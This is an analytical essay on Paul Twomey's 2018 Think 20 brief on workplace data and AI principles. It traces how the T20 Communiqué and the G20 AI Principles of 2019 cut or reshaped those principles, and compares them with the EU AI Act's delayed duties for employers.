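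Under that principle, the wealth AI creates should benefit workers and society as well as innovators. Twomey expected that wealth to be large, citing a forecast by the consultancy Accenture that AI could double annual economic growth rates in twelve developed economies by 2035. He does not say how the gains should be shared. Higher wages, taxes on profits and cheaper products would all share them in some sense, so a company could claim to comply by cutting its prices. UNI had called for prosperity to be distributed "broadly and equally", but Twomey omitted both words. He also says that access to AI should be open to all countries, without proposing how to achieve this.

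### Employers' duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act classes many workplace systems as high-risk, including recruitment software. AlgorithmWatch's *AI & labor law* also lists systems that decide on working conditions, promotions or dismissals, assign tasks according to people's behaviour or personal characteristics, or monitor and evaluate performance. Employers must inform workers and their representatives when they use high-risk systems that affect the employment relationship, but AlgorithmWatch notes that employers don't have to consult them. On this point, the Act gives workers little more than Twomey's principles would have.

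The duties on high-risk employment systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. According to the law firm Cobalt, they were delayed because the technical standards, the arrangements for assessing compliance and the European Commission's guidelines were not ready. Eight years after Twomey asked for human control that regulators could test, the EU had put human oversight into law but was still working out how to check for it.

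Some EU lawmakers want rules specifically for the workplace. ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of ‘algorithmic management’ systems* reports that they have recommended human oversight of every decision that algorithmic management systems make or support. They also want workers to have the right to request an explanation of these decisions, and a review if they believe an employer has infringed their rights. Twomey's accountability principle contains much the same rights, but UNI's earlier list did too, so the resemblance is not evidence that the lawmakers had read his brief.

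## What the Think 20 and the G20 did with the proposal

Twomey gave G20 ministers two ways to adopt his principles, and they could have used both. In the quicker one, T20 members and officials would draft a document for the Digital Economy Task Force (the officials who prepare the digital ministers' meetings) in August 2018. In the slower one, ministers would set up a working group of governments, employers, unions, AI developers, researchers, lawyers and consumer organisations. The group would fill in the details, draft procedures for monitoring and compliance, and report during Japan's presidency in 2019.

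The T20 adopted a shortened version of the principles in September 2018, and the G20 adopted general principles on AI in June 2019. Nothing in the ministers' declarations from those two years suggests that they used either of the routes Twomey proposed.

### Too late for the ministers

The quick route depended on the task force holding its second meeting on 21 and 22 August, as Twomey expected. TradeArabia's *Digital Economy Task Force holds 2nd meeting* (2018) reported on 1 August that the meeting had already taken place, so the date in the brief was wrong or had changed. The agenda it describes covered measurement, digital government, women's access to technology, infrastructure and "Economy 4.0", but had no separate item on AI at work. Even a meeting on the dates in the brief would have left almost no time to negotiate, because the ministers met in Salta, Argentina, on 23 and 24 August.

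The ministers did issue principles that year, but on digital government. Their Salta declaration, the G20's *A Digital Agenda for Development* (2018), treats AI as one of several emerging technologies, alongside 5G and internet-connected devices. It encourages governments to consider "flexible legal frameworks" that foster innovation, and to take privacy and security into account. Its passage on the future of work is mostly about skills. The ministers also named AI among Japan's priorities for 2019, which kept the subject open, but they did not create the working group.

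Twomey had aimed both routes at the digital ministers. The G20's labour ministers met separately, in Mendoza on 6 and 7 September, and the main text of their declaration, *Fostering opportunities for an inclusive, fair and Sustainable Future of Work* (2018), does not mention AI. An annex on work through digital platforms comes closer to his concerns. It encourages transparency about earnings and working conditions and calls on governments to tackle discrimination, but it does not ask platforms to explain how their software assigns work, such as which delivery rider gets the next order.

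The labour ministers might still have been the better audience. They already had national Employment Plans and had agreed to report on their actions under them, so they could have added a commitment on workers' data and reported on it in the same way. The digital ministers had a new online repository where governments could choose to post their policies.

### What the T20 kept and cut

T20 officials handed their Communiqué to Argentina's president, Mauricio Macri, on 17 September, according to tralac's *The T20 presents its public policy recommendations to the G20* (2018). The G20's digital and labour ministers had already held their meetings, so the main chance left to influence the G20 that year was the leaders' summit at the end of November.

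Getting into the Communiqué was still a success for Twomey. T20 members had written more than 80 briefs, and the document contains twenty proposals. Proposal 2, in T20 Argentina's *T20 Summit 2018* (2018), urges the G20 to develop a framework for data collection and AI in the workplace. It names his brief as its only source and repeats many of his sentences almost word for word. (Proposal 3, for an online platform on the jobs of the future, also rests on a single brief, so this was not a unique honour.)

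The T20 cut his seven data principles to six and his seven AI principles to four. It also shortened several of those it kept:

| Subject | Twomey | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Data used in career decisions | Employers inform workers, who can appeal against the data and the reasoning | Employers inform workers |
| Monitoring | Only for specific positive purposes, but allowed as an "indirect consequence" of running the firm efficiently | Only for specific positive purposes |
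| Review of data by "many eyes" | Includes workers who know the job | Omitted |
| Human control of AI | Mandatory and testable by regulators | The same |
| Fairness | Same recommendations for similar people, plus regular tests for bias | Same recommendations for similar people |
| Shared benefits, reliability and transparency | A principle for each | Omitted |
| Accountability | Covers designers and deployers; adds rights to explanation, appeal and human review | Covers designers and deployers |

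Workers lost most of their means of contesting a decision. Under Proposal 2, an employer would have to tell a clerk that it had used data about her when deciding whether to promote her, and she could correct any errors in the data. But she would have no right to learn how the software had reached its result, to appeal, or to have a person review her case.

Regulators were still supposed to test whether humans controlled an AI system, but the T20 had dropped the transparency principle that would have helped them do it.

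The T20 turned Twomey's demand for consistent recommendations into a definition of fairness, writing that systems should be fair and inclusive, "i.e." make the same recommendations for people with similar characteristics or qualifications. Recruitment software with a 10 km distance limit meets that definition, and the T20 cut the tests that might have exposed the limit's effect on poorer applicants.

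On monitoring, though, the shorter version protected workers better. The T20 left out Twomey's allowances for monitoring that was a side effect of efficient management or was not the "primary intent" of the technology. It kept his statement that data collection must not grow into broad monitoring of staff, and the limit to "specific positive purposes". Employers could still have argued over which purposes are positive, but they could not have defended monitoring by calling it incidental.

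Some of the missing material appears in Proposal 1, which calls on G20 leaders to "reinforce training in the workplace" and support people changing jobs, so that countries and people share the benefits of new technology. Twomey had written that "ongoing training in the workplace should be reinforced" and had also called for transition support and shared benefits. The wording is similar enough that borrowing is plausible, but Proposal 1 lists six other briefs as its sources and omits his, and calls for retraining were common at the time.

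Lack of space may explain most of the cuts, since officials could find the full text in the brief. It is a less likely reason for leaving out the working group, which would have taken only a sentence to include. Without that group, the G20 would "work towards" a framework under Proposal 2 with no deadline and nobody assigned to draft it.

In the G20 (2018) declaration from Buenos Aires, dated 1 December, the leaders promised to promote decent work, retrain workers and improve conditions in all forms of employment, including platform work. On AI they promised only to "continue our work", in a sentence that also covers emerging technologies and new business platforms, and they did not connect AI with the treatment of workers.

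The leaders endorsed a Menu of Policy Options for the Future of Work, for countries to use "considering individual country circumstances". Proposal 1 had also asked for a flexible menu, but the similarity is weak evidence of T20 influence. Finance ministers had endorsed the menu before the T20 handed over its Communiqué, as the labour ministers noted in Mendoza, and qualifications about national circumstances are common in G20 declarations.

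### The G20 AI Principles of 2019

Japan's presidency produced the G20's first set of principles on AI. Trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June and attached the principles to their statement, G20 (2019). The ministers describe the principles as non-binding and say they drew them from the OECD's Recommendation on AI. They thank the T20 and its counterparts collectively for their contributions but do not mention Twomey or Proposal 2.

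The ministers "support" the five principles in the first half of the text, which are for the people and organisations that develop and operate AI. They only "take note" of the second half, which contains the recommendations to governments and most of the document's material on jobs. In diplomatic language, to "take note" of a text is to acknowledge it without endorsing it.

Twomey wanted human control to be mandatory. The G20's version is much weaker, asking for safeguards "such as capacity for human determination" that suit the context and the state of the art. A company sorting thousands of job applications could therefore argue that it was impractical to have a person check each rejection.

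Workers do somewhat better on explanations. Under the G20 text, people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, "including in the workplace", and those it affects should be able to understand the outcome. Anyone adversely affected should be able to challenge that outcome, using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. An applicant whom the recruitment software rejected because of distance could therefore learn why and challenge the rejection. This restores much of what the T20 had cut, but the text does not promise that a human will consider the challenge.

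The G20 text has no equivalent of Twomey's algorithmic verifiability, so it would not give the rejected applicant or anyone else a way to find out whether the software was rejecting poorer people in general.

The G20's wording on reliability is more realistic than Twomey's "exhaustive testing". The G20 asks that AI work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions without posing an "unreasonable safety risk". It also wants developers and operators to be able to trace the data, processes and decisions involved, which would give accident investigators the kind of record that Twomey's proposal left out.

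The largest gap concerns data about workers. The G20 lists privacy, data protection and "internationally recognized labor rights" among the values that people working with AI should respect, but it does not turn them into specific duties for employers. It gives workers no right to know what their employer collects or to correct it, and sets no limit on monitoring. Half of the brief therefore has almost no counterpart in the G20 text. The text would help a clerk whose managers rank her from a log of claims only if an AI system produced the ranking, and then mainly by letting her challenge the result.

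The recommendations to governments, however, cover job losses more fully than Twomey's principles do. They call for a "fair transition" with training throughout working life, support for people who lose their jobs and access to new opportunities. They also mention social dialogue (talks between governments, employers and unions), which Twomey's principles do not, although he wanted unions in his working group. The G20 only took note of these recommendations.

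The ministers in Tsukuba also noted the views of participants at a Digital Economy Multi-stakeholder Conference. Such a conference can include the same kinds of people as Twomey's working group, but the ministers' statement does not mention any group that had spent the year drafting workplace rules.

### Did the brief influence anyone?

Both the brief and the G20 AI Principles call for fairness, privacy, transparency, reliability and accountability. By 2019 many other documents did too. In their 2019 survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found 84 sets of ethical principles or guidelines. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. Two lists written independently in those years would probably have shared most of their headings.

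The G20 text contains none of the brief's distinctive ideas, such as regulators testing human control or "many eyes" reviewing data, which would be better evidence of influence. The stated source of the G20 AI Principles is the OECD, and no document links them to Twomey, so there is no good reason to credit him with them.

The brief also seems to have attracted limited attention from researchers. Jobin and colleagues' list includes the principles from Microsoft and UNI Global Union, on which Twomey drew heavily, and a paper from the Women 20, another group that advises the G20. It includes nothing from Twomey, CIGI or the T20. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a Harvard survey of 36 texts, includes a T20 document from July 2018 that is probably the brief. Inclusion in a survey shows only that its compilers found a document, so neither survey is much evidence of whether governments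 read the brief.

The survey of 84 documents gives a reason to take the subject to the G20. Nearly all the guidelines with a national origin came from richer countries, and no African or South American country had a document of its own on the list. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all belong to the G20, so an agreement there could reach governments that had played little part in writing the existing guidelines.

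### Principles without enforcement

Posada (2020), in *The Future of Work Is Here*, argues that ethical frameworks alone cannot guarantee workers' rights, because they lack means of enforcement and do not represent everyone with a stake. His argument covers AI frameworks in general, but most of it applies to Twomey's brief. If an employer ignored Twomey's principles, a worker could not enforce them in court. A government could endorse them at the G20 and then ignore them without legal consequences.

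Twomey's proposed working group would have partly addressed the complaint about representation by giving seats to unions, employers and consumer organisations. It would also have recommended procedures for monitoring and compliance, so he evidently understood that a list of principles was not enough. But the G20 has no inspectors or courts, so the group could at most have recommended rules for governments to enforce at home. It might have persuaded governments to report publicly on their progress, which can embarrass those that have done nothing. Twomey does not say whether he wanted such reporting.

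Posada's other criticism is harder to answer from the brief. He points out that debates about AI and labour concentrate on workplaces that use the technology and neglect the human labour that goes into AI itself. Twomey neglects it too. He wants experienced workers to check the data that employers feed into AI, but he says nothing specific about the pay or conditions of people who prepare such data for a living. His data principles would cover them only as they would cover any other employee or contractor.

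In 2020, a working group resembling the one Twomey proposed appeared outside the G20. The Global Partnership on AI, an international body that brings governments and experts together, set up a group on the future of work with 27 experts from 15 countries. According to GPAI (2020), the group planned to study real cases and future scenarios, and to ask how employers could introduce AI while preserving job quality, health and safety. This covers much of Twomey's subject, but the group aimed to build a shared understanding of the problem, while he wanted one that would draft compliance procedures for ministers. The group's published aims do not mention his proposal.

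### Where the G20 and Twomey went next

Later G20 work on AI often had other aims. In a statement on reskilling employees, T20 (2020) proposed that G20 countries use AI-based learning tools to expand workplace training and help workers adapt. An annex to the G20 (2021) declaration from Trieste, under Italy's presidency, gives examples of policies that help small firms and start-ups adopt AI. Both aims are compatible with protecting workers from AI, but neither requires governments to do so.

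In their declaration from Maceió, Brazil, the G20's digital ministers discussed AI as a means to sustainable development and lower inequality (G20, 2024). This is close to Twomey's hope that workers and society would share the wealth AI creates, but further from his demand that employers tell workers what data they hold.

Twomey later wrote a brief with Kirsten Martin on the duties of firms that hold people's data. He had touched on this subject in 2018, when he cited Facebook as a warning to employers.
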